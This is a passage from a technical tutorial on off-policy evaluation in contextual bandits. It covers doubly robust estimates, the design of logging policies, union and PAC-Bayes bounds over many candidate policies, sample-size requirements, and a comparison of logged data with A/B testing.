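### Subtracting a predicted reward

Suppose we have a prediction r̂(x, a) of the reward of every action in every context, perhaps from a model fitted to other data. The doubly robust estimate uses the prediction as a starting point and applies the importance weight only to the error in it:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

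Under the logging policy, w × r̂ has the same average as the sum it is subtracted from, so the predictions cancel and the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. The name refers to a second safeguard, which is that accurate predictions keep the estimate unbiased when the recorded probabilities are wrong. Both properties require predictions that don't depend on the records they are applied to. Agarwal and Kakade describe the usual remedy of splitting the log in half, fitting a model on each half, applying it to the other half and averaging the two estimates.

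Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, give the variance per record in a form that shows what the predictions can change:

$$\sigma_{DR}^2 = \mathbb{E}[w^2s^2] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu}\big(w(\bar r - \hat r)\mid x\big)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(V(\pi|x)\big)$$

Only the action term has changed, with r̄ − r̂ in place of r̄. The table works this out for the editor's policy.

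| Prediction | Reward noise | Action term | Context term | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (importance sampling) | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.0225 | 0.92 |
| the true click rates | 0.675 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.70 |
| 0.45 for every article | 0.675 | 0.048 | 0.0225 | 0.75 |
| 1 for every article | 0.675 | 1.000 | 0.0225 | 1.70 |

Even perfect predictions of the click probability reduce the variance by only 24%, because whether a particular visitor will click on a particular occasion remains uncertain. A single rough guess achieves most of that reduction, while very inaccurate predictions nearly double the variance.

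When clicks are rare, most of the variance comes from reward noise. If a deterministic policy always picks an article that the logging policy showed with probability 0.01, and 5% of visitors click on it, the variance per visitor is 5.0 without reward predictions and 4.75 with perfect ones. For small click rates, perfect predictions reduce the variance by a proportion about equal to the click rate. If every visitor would click, they reduce it from 99 to zero.

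In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) took nine public classification data sets, hid the outcome of every label except one picked at random for each example, and estimated a classifier's error rate 500 times on each data set. The doubly robust estimate had a lower root mean squared error than importance sampling. These data strongly favour the doubly robust estimate because each example has one correct label, so there is very little reward noise. The gain would be smaller on a log of clicks.

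Better estimators can't remove the reward noise either, at least on long logs. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2018) prove in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* that no estimator whose error approaches a bell curve can have a long-run variance below the reward noise plus the context term, which is 0.70 for the editor's policy. They reach this limit without a reward model by dividing by logging probabilities estimated from the log, even when the true ones are known.

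An estimator can reach the limit only if the reward pattern is learnable. Wang and colleagues consider contexts so varied that none repeats, with rewards that need not follow any pattern. In that setting, if mean rewards can take any value up to 1 and the logs are long enough, every estimator has some case in which its mean squared error is at least S/(700n). The constant is far too small for the bound to be useful in practice, but the result does mean that S is the right quantity for judging worst-case error.

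A guarantee made in advance can't rely on the reward predictions being accurate. If we know only that they lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the doubly robust variance is S + 1/4, where 1/4 covers the context term. Unlike the importance-sampled estimate, the doubly robust estimate can fall far below the true value as well as far above it. For example, a record with weight 100, a predicted reward of 0.5 and no click subtracts 50. The range term therefore needs the largest weight for errors in both directions.

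### Choosing the logging probabilities

A site that has yet to collect its log can lower the variance by choosing μ. For one known policy, σ² equals the average over contexts of Σ π(a|x)² E[r²|x, a]/μ(a|x), minus V(π)², and only the sum depends on μ. Minimising it in each context, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the rule of Tucker and Joachims (2022), in *Variance-Optimal Augmentation Logging for Counterfactual Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*:

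$$\mu(a|x) \;\propto\; \pi(a|x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2\,|\,x,a]}$$

For clicks, the square root is of the click rate, and Douglas and colleagues arrive at the same rule. Their variance formula omits the context term, but this doesn't affect the best choice of μ because the term doesn't depend on μ. In one of their examples, two items have click rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy picks them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The best logging policy shows the first item with probability 0.25. The variance is then 0.112, compared with 0.148 if the site ran the new policy, so a well-chosen logging policy can give a lower variance than a live experiment. If the new policy is deterministic, the best logging policy is the new policy itself.

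The logging probabilities that minimize variance are different for the doubly robust estimate, because its predictions already account for the mean rewards. For comparing two treatments, *Efficient Adaptive Experimental Design for Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2020) derives probabilities proportional to the standard deviation of each treatment's outcome, whereas importance sampling would use the square root of the average squared outcome.

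Tucker and Joachims mainly study how to add to an existing log. They weight every record using the probability of its action under the old and new logs combined. If 100 of the editor's 1,000 visits come from the proposed policy and 900 from the old one, teenagers in the combined log see sport with probability 0.28 instead of 0.2, and S falls from 3.125 to 2.4.

All this assumes that the site knows which policy it wants to evaluate. If it knows neither the policy nor the rewards, Douglas and colleagues show that uniform logging has the smallest worst-case error. If it has a list of candidate policies, Douglas and colleagues replace π(a|x) in the rule with the root mean square of the candidates' probabilities, which minimises the average error over the list. Tucker and Joachims instead use π_max, the largest probability that any candidate gives the action. Replacing π with π_max in the sum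 bounds the variance of every candidate at once.

The π_max bound is loose for deterministic candidates. Suppose that together they recommend m different articles to a given visitor, and the site shows one of the m uniformly at random. The bound counts m² for that visitor, as though one policy took all m actions, but any single candidate has a weight of m or 0 and contributes only m to S. A thousand deterministic candidates choosing from a list of ten articles can therefore share one log in which none has an S above 10. Articles that no candidate recommends never appear in such a log, so it can't be used to evaluate a later policy that recommends them.

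## What does it cost to bound every candidate policy at once?

One log can be used to estimate the values of many policies, but the highest estimate is usually too high. Suppose 1,000 deterministic policies each have a true value of 0.5, and the log contains 10,000 visits on which the site picked one of ten articles uniformly at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. A weighted reward is then 10 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its variance is 4.75, so each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.022. If the 1,000 estimates were independent, the highest would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the true value, at about 0.57. Independence is a close approximation here, because the estimates for two policies with unrelated choices have a correlation of only about 0.05.

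For a single policy, Bernstein's inequality with δ = 0.05 and the true variance gives an error bound of 0.060. In about 95% of logs, the estimate for at least one of the 1,000 policies exceeds its true value by more than 0.060. Using the cruder variance bound of 1/p_min = 10 raises the error bound to 0.087. This usually covers the error for the policy with the highest estimate, but only because 10 is twice the true variance. With a million candidates, the highest estimate would be 0.11 too high on average.

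### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So we give each policy a smaller failure probability, δ/|Π| instead of δ, and let ε_π be the error that Bernstein's inequality then allows for policy π. Adding up the failures gives

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } \pi\in\Pi \text{ has } |\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)| > \varepsilon_\pi\big) \;\le\; \sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\frac{\delta}{|\Pi|} \;=\; \delta$$

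The estimates all come from the same log and may depend on each other in any way, since the union bound doesn't need independence. The only change to Bernstein's inequality is that ln(2/δ) becomes L = ln(2|Π|/δ). With σ² ≤ 1/p_min, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy in Π,

$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2L}{n\,p_{\min}}} + \frac{L}{3\,n\,p_{\min}}$$

This table applies it to the example, with δ = 0.05.

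| Candidates | L | Average excess of the highest estimate | Error bound with σ² = 4.75 | Error bound with σ² ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.03 | 0.077 | 0.112 |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 0.07 | 0.104 | 0.149 |
| 1,000,000 | 17.5 | 0.11 | 0.135 | 0.193 |

Going from one candidate to a million slightly more than doubles the error. With Chebyshev's inequality, the error grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so 1,000 candidates would raise it from 0.097 to 3.1.

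Any other bound that must hold at the same time also uses part of δ. In *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023), the logarithm is ln(4|Π|/α), where α is the failure probability. The 2 becomes a 4 because the proof also bounds a measure of overlap estimated from the logged data.

The union bound doesn't require the policies to have the same error. Each one can keep its own variance σ²_π and its own largest weight b_π:

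$$|\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_\pi^2L}{n}} + \frac{b_\pi L}{3n}\qquad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

Agarwal and Kakade remark that a Bernstein bound for a whole class needs a uniform upper bound on the variance, but this is true only if we want one error bound that covers every candidate. Separate bounds are often much tighter, because importance sampling estimates different candidates with vastly different variances, as Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*.

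Suppose one of the 1,000 candidates draws an article uniformly on 90% of visits, as the logging policy did, and follows its own rule on the other 10%. Its largest weight is 1.9 and its S is 1.09, so its error bound is 0.049. A deterministic candidate on the same list, with S = 10, has a bound of 0.149.

### Picking the highest estimate

Let ε be an error that holds for the whole list, π̂ the policy with the highest estimate and π* the policy with the highest true value. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, then

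$$V(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\pi)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; V(\pi^*)-2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps apply the error bound, once to each policy, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest estimate. The chosen policy is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one on the list. Agarwal and Kakade prove this with Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the loss at 0.46 in the example. Bernstein's inequality with σ² ≤ 10 reduces that bound to 0.30.

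The same inequalities can shorten the list of candidate policies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy's estimate is within 2ε of the highest estimate, so any policy whose estimate is further below can be dropped.

When all 1,000 policies are worth 0.5, choosing the one with the highest estimate loses nothing, but the reported value of 0.57 is too high. Now suppose one policy is worth 0.55 and the other 999 are worth 0.5. The better policy has the highest estimate in only about one log in five, because its estimate has to exceed the highest of 999 others. In the other four, the site loses 0.05, well within the guarantee of 0.30.

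The factor of 2 is pessimistic. We don't know which policy is π*, but the log has no influence on which one it is, so its estimate needs only the single-policy bound. It also matters only if that estimate is too low, while for every other policy only an estimate that is too high can mislead us. Giving half of δ to overestimates anywhere on the list and half to an underestimate of π* yields

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi^*) - \Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2L}{n}}+\tfrac{bL}{3n}\Big] - \Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{2\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\tfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{3n}\Big]$$

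Here σ² and b are upper limits that hold for every policy on the list. The possible loss falls from 0.30 to 0.235. The last term has 1 in place of b, as it always does for underestimates. Gabbianelli and colleagues also use this asymmetry between overestimates and underestimates. They attribute the weakness of earlier results to two-sided inequalities that treat the two alike.

If the candidates have different errors, the loss is at most the error of the chosen policy plus that of the best one. The policy with the highest estimate may have a very large error, which is a reason to choose the policy whose interval has the highest lower end instead, as a later section explains.

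### Giving some policies a larger share of δ

An equal split of δ treats every candidate as equally likely to be the one we want. We can instead give each policy a share q(π) of the failure probability, as long as the shares add up to at most 1. The proof is unchanged, and the logarithm for policy π becomes

$$L_\pi = \ln\frac{2}{q(\pi)\,\delta}$$

Seldin calls the result for classification rules the Occam's razor bound and describes δ as a budget. Suppose ten of the 1,000 candidates come from experienced editors and the site expects one of them to win. It splits half of δ among those ten and the other half among the remaining 990. With σ² ≤ 10, the error for each favourite falls from 0.149 to 0.118, while for each of the others it rises only to 0.154. A wrong guess about the favourites does little harm, because it adds at most about ln 2 to the logarithm for any candidate.

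The shares can cover an infinite list of policies. If the i-th policy gets 1/(i(i+1)), the shares add up to 1. The thousandth policy then has the same penalty as if it were one of about a million policies with equal shares. Seldin uses a similar series for decision trees, which reach a yes or no by asking a sequence of yes/no questions. There are 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, or 256 for depth 3 and about 4 billion for depth 5. Depth d gets a share of 1/2^(d+1), divided equally among the trees of that depth. Allowing any depth therefore adds only (d + 1) ln 2 to the penalty, far less than choosing among the trees of one depth does.

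The shares of δ must be fixed before anyone sees the estimates. Otherwise, all of δ could go to the selected policy, and its bound would be the single-policy bound that failed at the start of this section.

### Near-copies and infinite classes

The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of the estimates, which would give the exact chance of at least one failure if no two estimates ever failed on the same log. The bound is almost exact for independent estimates. If 1,000 of them each fail with probability 0.00005, the chance of at least one failure is 4.9%, and the union bound is 5%.

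The union bound is wider than necessary when the candidates are near-copies of one another. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are small adjustments of one rule, and any two of them choose differently on 0.1% of visits. Only about ten of the 10,000 records can contribute to the difference between two candidates' estimates. That difference has a standard deviation of 0.001, against 0.022 for each estimate. The estimates therefore have nearly the same error, so a bound that holds for all of them should be only slightly wider than a bound for one. L still contains ln 1,000 because the union bound depends on the number of policies, although Seldin notes that the richness of the set is what matters.

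With infinitely many policies, the plain count gives no bound, but some infinite classes can still be bounded. One example is the class of all policies that show sport to visitors younger than some age c and politics to the rest. On a log of 10,000 visits, these policies fall into at most 10,001 groups, and all policies in a group make the same choice on every record. Seldin argues that the log can only influence the choice between groups, so choosing within a group adds no selection bias. We can't just put 10,001 into L, because the groups depend on which visitors came. The standard proofs avoid this problem by comparing the log with an imaginary second log of the same size, which makes the constants larger.

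A different shortcut works for randomised policies when there are finitely many contexts. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) uses the fact that every randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. The randomised policy's value and estimate are the same mixture of the deterministic policies' values and estimates, so its error can't exceed the largest of their errors. With K actions and m contexts there are K^m deterministic policies. Two types of visitor, adults and teenagers, and two articles give four deterministic policies, and a bound that holds for all four at once also holds for every randomised policy. But with 100 types of visitor and ten articles there are 10^100, and the error bound for 10,000 records is 0.76.

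Three other measures can take the place of |Π|.

**The Natarajan dimension** measures how flexible a class of deterministic policies is. It is the largest number of contexts for which we can name two different actions each, such that the class contains a policy for every combination of those choices. For the age rule it is 1, because the rule can show either article at a single age, but no threshold gives politics to the younger of two visitors and sport to the older. Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, list linear rules, decision trees, random forests and neural networks among the classes whose Natarajan dimension has a known finite limit. Their error bound holds for all policies at once, and for each policy it is a complexity factor, based on this dimension, times the estimated standard deviation of that policy's own value estimate.

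**A covering number** is the smallest number of policies such that every policy in the class is close to at least one of them. Zhou, Athey and Wager (2018), in *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning*, measure closeness by the share of contexts on which two policies choose differently. If two policies differ on a share α of the logged visits, their estimates differ by at most α/p_min, so an error bound for the covering policies extends to the whole class after being widened slightly. For decision trees of limited depth, Zhou and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the covering number grows only in proportion to ln(1/α) as the allowed difference α shrinks.

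Swaminathan and Joachims apply a covering number to the weighted rewards themselves. Their theorem bounds overestimates for every policy in a possibly infinite class, using each policy's sample variance and weights capped at M. Compared with the union bound, the constant under the square root is 18 instead of 2, and the range term has 15 instead of 1/3. In the 10,000-record example, with M = 10, a sample variance of 4.75 and a covering number of 1,000, their error bound is 0.51, against 0.104 for the union bound over 1,000 policies. For a log of this size, the theorem is mostly useful as a guide to which quantities matter. Swaminathan and Joachims use it that way in their learning method, which keeps the variance penalty and leaves out the covering number.

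**PAC-Bayes** bounds apply to a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. We fix a distribution P (the prior) before seeing the log and may choose any other distribution Q afterwards. The bound loosens as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P grows. This divergence is the average of ln(Q(π)/P(π)) when we draw π from Q. If P is uniform over 1,000 policies and Q puts everything on one of them, the divergence is ln 1,000 = 6.9, the same as in the union bound. If a site doesn't need a single winner and spreads Q evenly over the best 100, the divergence falls to ln 10 = 2.3.

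Drawing a policy from Q on each visit amounts to running one randomised policy, and the importance-sampling estimate for that policy is the average of the estimates under Q. Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Unified PAC-Bayesian Study of Pessimism for Offline Policy Learning*, use this to turn a bound on averages into a bound for a policy that a site could run. Their bound is again looser than the plain union bound where both apply. For one policy out of the 1,000, it is about 0.21 at best. However, it covers continuous families of policies and allows a prior centred on the logging policy, so that the penalty grows as candidates move further away. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) presents this as the main difference from covering numbers, which give every policy in the class the same penalty. The PAC-Bayes bound is tighter only if the prior is well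 chosen.

### Candidates trained on the log

In practice, a learning algorithm often uses the log to produce the candidates. The number of candidates it returns then has little to do with how much selection took place.

As an extreme case, suppose no two visitors have the same context, and visitors click on any article with probability 0.5. An algorithm memorises the log and produces a policy that chooses the logged article for each visitor who clicked and a different article for everyone else. Every logged click then has a weight of 10, so the estimate is 10 × 0.5 = 5, while the policy's true value is 0.5. The list contains only this policy, so the single-policy bound on the error would be 0.087, but the actual error is 4.5.

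The algorithm could have returned any of ten choices for each of 10,000 visitors, so there are 10^10,000 candidate policies. Using that number in L gives an error bound of about 14, which is correct but too large to be useful.

Importance sampling is unbiased only if the candidate is statistically independent of the log used to score it (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026, *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*). The simplest fix is to train on one part of the log and score on the rest. If an algorithm trains on 5,000 of the 10,000 records and returns ten finalists, scoring them on the other 5,000 gives an error bound of 0.159, with |Π| = 10 and σ² ≤ 10.

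The alternative to splitting the log is to keep it whole and bound every policy that training could have returned. The bound depends on L and n only through L/n, so halving the log has the same effect as doubling L. With k finalists, the two approaches give the same error bound when training could have returned 2k²/δ policies. For δ = 0.05, that is 4,000 policies for ten finalists and 40 for one. Above those numbers, splitting gives the tighter bound. However, training on half the data will probably produce worse policies, which the bound doesn't account for.

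Training can use the contexts of the held-out visitors as well as its own half of the data. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), the algorithm sees these contexts but not the actions or rewards. Because training has not used the site's random draws or the clicks, the estimate remains unbiased for those visitors. The algorithm can use the contexts to favour policies whose estimates will have a low variance.

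A held-out log doesn't make every kind of estimate reliable. Bastani and colleagues surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and all but two had scored the policies with a predictive model of the outcomes. They then simulated a setting in which no assignment of refugees to cities could beat a random one, and the model-based method still reported employment gains of around 60%. In their analysis, such false gains can persist even when one half of the data trains the model that chooses the policy and the other half trains the model that scores it, because both models can share the same systematic errors. Importance sampling avoids this problem because it uses the actual rewards and known probabilities.

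The held-out log also stops being fresh once it influences a choice. Seldin gives the example of someone who dislikes one method's held-out score, tries a neural network, sees a better score and adopts it. The network's score is now the higher of two, so it has a selection bias. Counting both policies in |Π| accounts for this if both were on the list beforehand. If an analyst designs each new policy after seeing the previous score, |Π| has to include every policy they might have tried had the scores come out differently, not just the ones they did try.

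The number of policies the bound must cover can be small if the feedback is limited. Suppose an analyst who follows a fixed plan submits ten policies in turn and learns after each one only whether it beat the current system. There is one possible first policy, at most two possible second policies, at most four third policies and so on, for a total of at most 1,023. A bound with |Π| = 1,023 therefore covers whichever ten the analyst submits. If the analyst sees every score to several decimals, the number of possible policies is vastly larger.

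Statisticians have also developed corrections that use the full log for both training and scoring, for instance by deriving the distribution of an estimate given that its policy was selected. Bastani and colleagues report that these corrections generally use the data more efficiently than splitting does, but each must be tailored to a particular optimisation method. A bound over the whole class holds for any training procedure, provided that someone fixed the class before running the procedure on the log.

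## How many samples does a sound estimate need?

To plan a log, we fix the target error ε and solve the class-wide bound for n. The tail form of Bernstein's inequality limits the chance that one estimate is wrong by ε or more, and the union bound multiplies that chance by the number of candidates:

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } \pi\in\Pi \text{ has } |\hat V(\pi)-V(\pi)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; 2|\Pi|\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2+2\varepsilon/(3p_{\min})}\right)$$

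The right-hand side is at most δ when

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sigma^2+\frac{\varepsilon}{3p_{\min}}\Big), \qquad L=\ln\frac{2|\Pi|}{\delta}$$

Here σ² can be any upper limit on the variance that holds for every candidate. If we know only the smallest logging probability, we put in σ² ≤ 1/p_min and get

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big)$$

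For the news editor's proposal, with p_min = 0.2 and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 15,000 records. About 3,000 would be enough if the editor knew the true variance, 0.92, but in practice it is unknown. A live trial needs 738 visits.

The table uses the last formula with ε = δ = 0.05. The Hoeffding columns use n ≥ L/(2 p_min² ε²), which comes from solving Hoeffding's inequality for n.

| Candidates | L | Bernstein, p_min = 0.1 | Hoeffding, p_min = 0.1 | Bernstein, p_min = 0.01 | Hoeffding, p_min = 0.01 |
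|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 30,000 | 74,000 | 300,000 | 7.4 million |
| 10 | 6.0 | 49,000 | 120,000 | 487,000 | 12 million |
| 1,000 | 10.6 | 86,000 | 212,000 | 862,000 | 21 million |
| 1,000,000 | 17.5 | 142,000 | 350,000 | 1.42 million | 35 million |

At p_min = 0.1, doubling the list of candidates requires about 5,600 extra records, whether the list grows from one to two or from a million to two million. Halving ε requires many more, raising the total for a single policy from 30,000 to 119,000. Halving p_min doubles the Bernstein sample size and quadruples the Hoeffding one. The Yahoo! logs from 2009, with 40 million events and about 20 articles to choose from, are long enough to bound the errors of a million policies at about 0.004.

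Steier (2025) observes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that nearly every sample-size bound in that field is roughly a product of coverage, complexity, 1/ε² and ln(1/δ). The formula above has this form, with 1/p_min as the coverage, except that it adds the complexity and confidence terms instead of multiplying them, so L = ln|Π| + ln(2/δ). For a million candidates at δ = 0.05, the sum is 17.5, while the product of ln|Π| and ln(1/δ) would be 41.

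A policy close to the logging policy needs fewer records than the table shows, because S can replace 1/p_min as the upper bound on σ² (explained in the section on enormous weights). Solving Agarwal and Kakade's misprinted bound for n would give only about 660 records for one policy at p_min = 0.1.

Choosing a policy from a list takes more data than evaluating the policies on it. The policy with the highest estimate can be up to 2ε worse than the best one, so keeping the loss to at most 0.05 requires ε = 0.025. With a million candidates and p_min = 0.1, this takes about 565,000 records. The sharper argument from the previous section, which needs only a single-policy bound for the best policy's estimate, lowers the number to about 300,000.

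### Rare rewards

A target error of 0.05 is useless for a policy whose value is 0.01. Suppose we want to know such a value to within 0.001, for one policy, with p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Using σ² ≤ 1/p_min, the formula gives 74 million records. But a weighted reward that is rarely anything but 0 has a small variance, and the limit σ² ≤ V(π)/p_min, a slightly looser form of the one proved earlier, turns the formula into

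$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2L}{p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}\Big(V+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big)$$

| What we assume about V | Limit on σ² | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | 74 million |
| V is at most 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.7 million |
| V is at most 0.01 | 0.1 | 762,000 |

For a live trial of a policy with a value of 0.01, Bernstein's inequality gives about 75,000 visits, a tenth of the 762,000 records needed from the log. If the log shows each of the policy's choices with probability 0.1, about 76,000 of those records show the article the policy would choose, and about 762 of these have a click. For an error of 10% of V at this confidence, the log needs about 760 such matching clicks, whatever the values of V and p_min. When rewards or actions are rare, matching clicks are rarer, so the log must be longer.

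We don't know V before collecting the log, so we again put in a safe upper limit. For a list of candidates, the limit has to cover the best of them. If the limit turns out to be too low, the guarantee still holds, provided that we don't carry the limit into the final calculation. Once the log exists, we can go back to Bernstein's inequality with the unknown V left in it:

$$|\hat V - V| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2VL}{n\,p_{\min}}}+\frac{L}{3\,n\,p_{\min}}$$

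The true value V satisfies this inequality with probability at least 1 − δ, so we keep every value of V that satisfies it. The inequality is quadratic in √V, and solving it gives an interval. For an estimate of 0.010 from 762,000 records, the interval runs from 0.0090 to 0.0111, nearly the same as if we had known V in advance. If the policy's value had been 0.03 instead, the error bound would have been 0.0017, larger than planned but still valid.

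### The multiworld-testing formula

People who build these systems often use a shorter formula. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, a later version of their Decision Service paper, write that a log of N records gives, for K policies at once, a confidence interval of size

$$\sqrt{\frac{C}{p_{\min}\,N}\,\ln\frac{K}{\delta}}$$

where C is a small constant. They call the approach multiworld testing. Lecuyer, Lockerman and colleagues (2017), in *Harvesting Randomness to Optimize Distributed Systems*, use the same formula to ask how much one could learn from the random choices that cloud systems already make, for example when they spread requests over servers.

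The formula is the variance term of Bernstein's bound, with the range term absorbed into the constant C. In a footnote, Agarwal and colleagues require only that N exceed 1/p_min, which is too weak. Suppose a policy always shows an article that the log showed with probability 0.01, every visitor clicks on it, and N is 101. With C = 2 and δ = 0.001, the formula bounds the error at 3.7 for this single policy. The error exceeds 3.7 when the article appears at least five times, which happens in 0.36% of logs, more than three times the allowed 0.1%. With a larger C, the bound still fails, but only at smaller values of δ, because the number of appearances has a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution.

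The failure does no practical harm because every policy value lies between 0 and 1, so an error bound of 3.7 is uninformative. Let q = L/(p_min N). Bernstein's error bound is then √(2q) + q/3, which is below 1 only if q is below 0.38, or equivalently if N is at least 2.6 L/p_min. For N this large, the range term is at most 15% of the variance term, and C = 2.7 covers both terms if the formula uses L as its logarithm. If it uses ln(K/δ), as printed, C = 3.3 is enough at δ = 0.05. The correct condition is therefore N of order L/p_min, and any logged dataset for which the formula gives a useful answer satisfies it.

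Lecuyer and colleagues' practical conclusions from the formula agree with Bernstein's bound. They plot the accuracy for a million policies and note that going from 1.7 to 3.4 million records improves it by less than 0.01. For a load balancer that picks uniformly among 25 clusters, p_min is 0.04, and the same increase in records lowers Bernstein's bound from 0.023 to 0.016.

### Is a log exponentially better than A/B testing?

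Both papers make the stronger claim that reusing a log in this way is exponentially more data-efficient than A/B testing, which runs each policy live on its own share of the traffic. They state that the error of an A/B test can be as large as C√((K/N) ln(K/δ)), which has K where the multiworld formula has 1/p_min. Lecuyer and colleagues argue that there are far fewer actions than policies, so 1/p_min is much smaller than K and the A/B test is exponentially worse.

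Whether that holds depends on K. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, K live tests need L/(2ε²) visits each. Comparing K times that number with the Bernstein requirement for the log, we find that L and ε² cancel, and the log needs less data when

$$K \;>\; \frac{4}{p_{\min}}\Big(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\Big)$$

With p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the log needs fewer samples than separate tests of each policy once there are at least 41 policies. If the site shows the usual article on 90% of visits and picks at random from all ten on the rest, as is common, p_min is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 407 policies. Lecuyer and colleagues illustrate their claim with a plot that goes up to 50 policies. For 50 policies, the log needs fewer samples under these bounds only if p_min is above about 0.08.

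Part of the log's disadvantage is avoidable. The 4 in the condition arises because a click has a variance of at most 1/4, so a live test never sees more than that, whereas our limit for the weighted reward is the full 1/p_min. We can recover most of this factor by subtracting one half from every reward and adding it back at the end, which is the doubly robust estimate with a predicted reward of one half for every action:

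$$\hat V_{1/2}(\pi)=\frac12+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\Big(r_i-\frac12\Big)$$

Since r − 1/2 lies between −1/2 and 1/2, the variance per record is at most S/4, and hence at most 1/(4p_min). The largest possible deviation from the mean also falls, from b to (b + 1)/2, where b is the largest weight. For ε = δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.1, the two versions compare with separate live tests as follows.

| Policies | Live tests, total visits | Log, plain estimate | Log, one half subtracted |
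|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 30,000 | 7,600 |
| 10 | 12,000 | 49,000 | 12,400 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 67,000 | 17,200 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 million | 86,000 | 22,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 billion | 142,000 | 36,300 |

Subtracting 1/2 from each reward lets logged data evaluate 11 or more policies with fewer samples than testing each policy separately. This works well when rewards could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. But for a policy worth 0.01, it would raise the variance from 0.1 to about 2.3 and make the estimate much less accurate.

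Subtracting a multiple of w − 1, whose average is known to be 0, is an example of using a control variate. Jeunen (2026), in *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods*, proves that the usual result of an A/B test, the difference between its groups' average rewards, is identical to an importance-sampling estimate with the best control variate. An A/B test is therefore also a log, in which the random draw picks a policy instead of an action. With K policies and equal shares, each draw has probability 1/K, which is why K appears in the A/B test's formula where 1/p_min appears in the importance-sampling formula. Because the test's result already includes the control variate, comparing it with a plain importance-sampling estimate gives the test a correction that the log could also have had.

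What is exponential is the number of policies that a log of a given length can handle. Solving the sample-size formula for |Π| gives

$$|\Pi| \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{n\,p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}{2(1+\varepsilon/3)}\right)$$

while the number of live tests that fit into n visits grows a little more slowly than n. The claim is thus correct for a fixed p_min and a growing list. For a list of ten, the bounds give no advantage to the log.

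Agarwal and colleagues say in a footnote that evaluating a billion policies takes as much data as 21 A/B tests. The natural logarithm of a billion is 20.7, so their figure probably leaves out 1/p_min and all the constants. By the bounds used here, a billion policies at p_min = 0.1 need about 199,000 records, as many visits as 117 live tests would take. Subtracting the half reduces this to the equivalent of 35 live tests. That is still very little data for a billion policies, but the number would be far higher at p_min = 0.01.

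Live tests also require more than data, and Lecuyer and colleagues consider it impractical to run more than a few hundred at a time, even on the most advanced infrastructure.

Live tests can share data as well. Testing J policies separately, with T outcomes each, takes JT outcomes. Wen (2026), in *Fast A/B/n Testing*, proposes a design in which two policies share an outcome whenever they would make the same decision for the same visitor. Each policy still produces the kind of record it would have produced alone, so the single-policy bounds still apply. The expected number of outcomes is T plus the expected number of disagreements between linked policies. If 999 of 1,000 candidates each differ from the remaining one on 0.1% of visits, separate tests would need 2.1 million outcomes and Wen's design about 4,200, far fewer than the 86,000 records in the table. Wen's count excludes the visitors,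 possibly many, who are inspected and skipped before the experiment reaches one on whom two policies disagree. The saving disappears if the candidates rarely agree.

### Why far fewer records cannot be enough

The argument so far shows how many records are sufficient. Fewer might be enough with a better estimator or a sharper inequality, so we also want to know how many are necessary.

Suppose all visitors are alike and a policy always shows an article that the logging policy shows with probability p_min. The article's click rate is either just under 1/2 − ε or just over 1/2 + ε. The policy's two possible values are more than 2ε apart, so no estimate can be within ε of both. A method that is within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ in either case could therefore be used to determine which of two biased coins produced the clicks. Only the records that show this article help with this,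 and there are about n p_min of them among n records.

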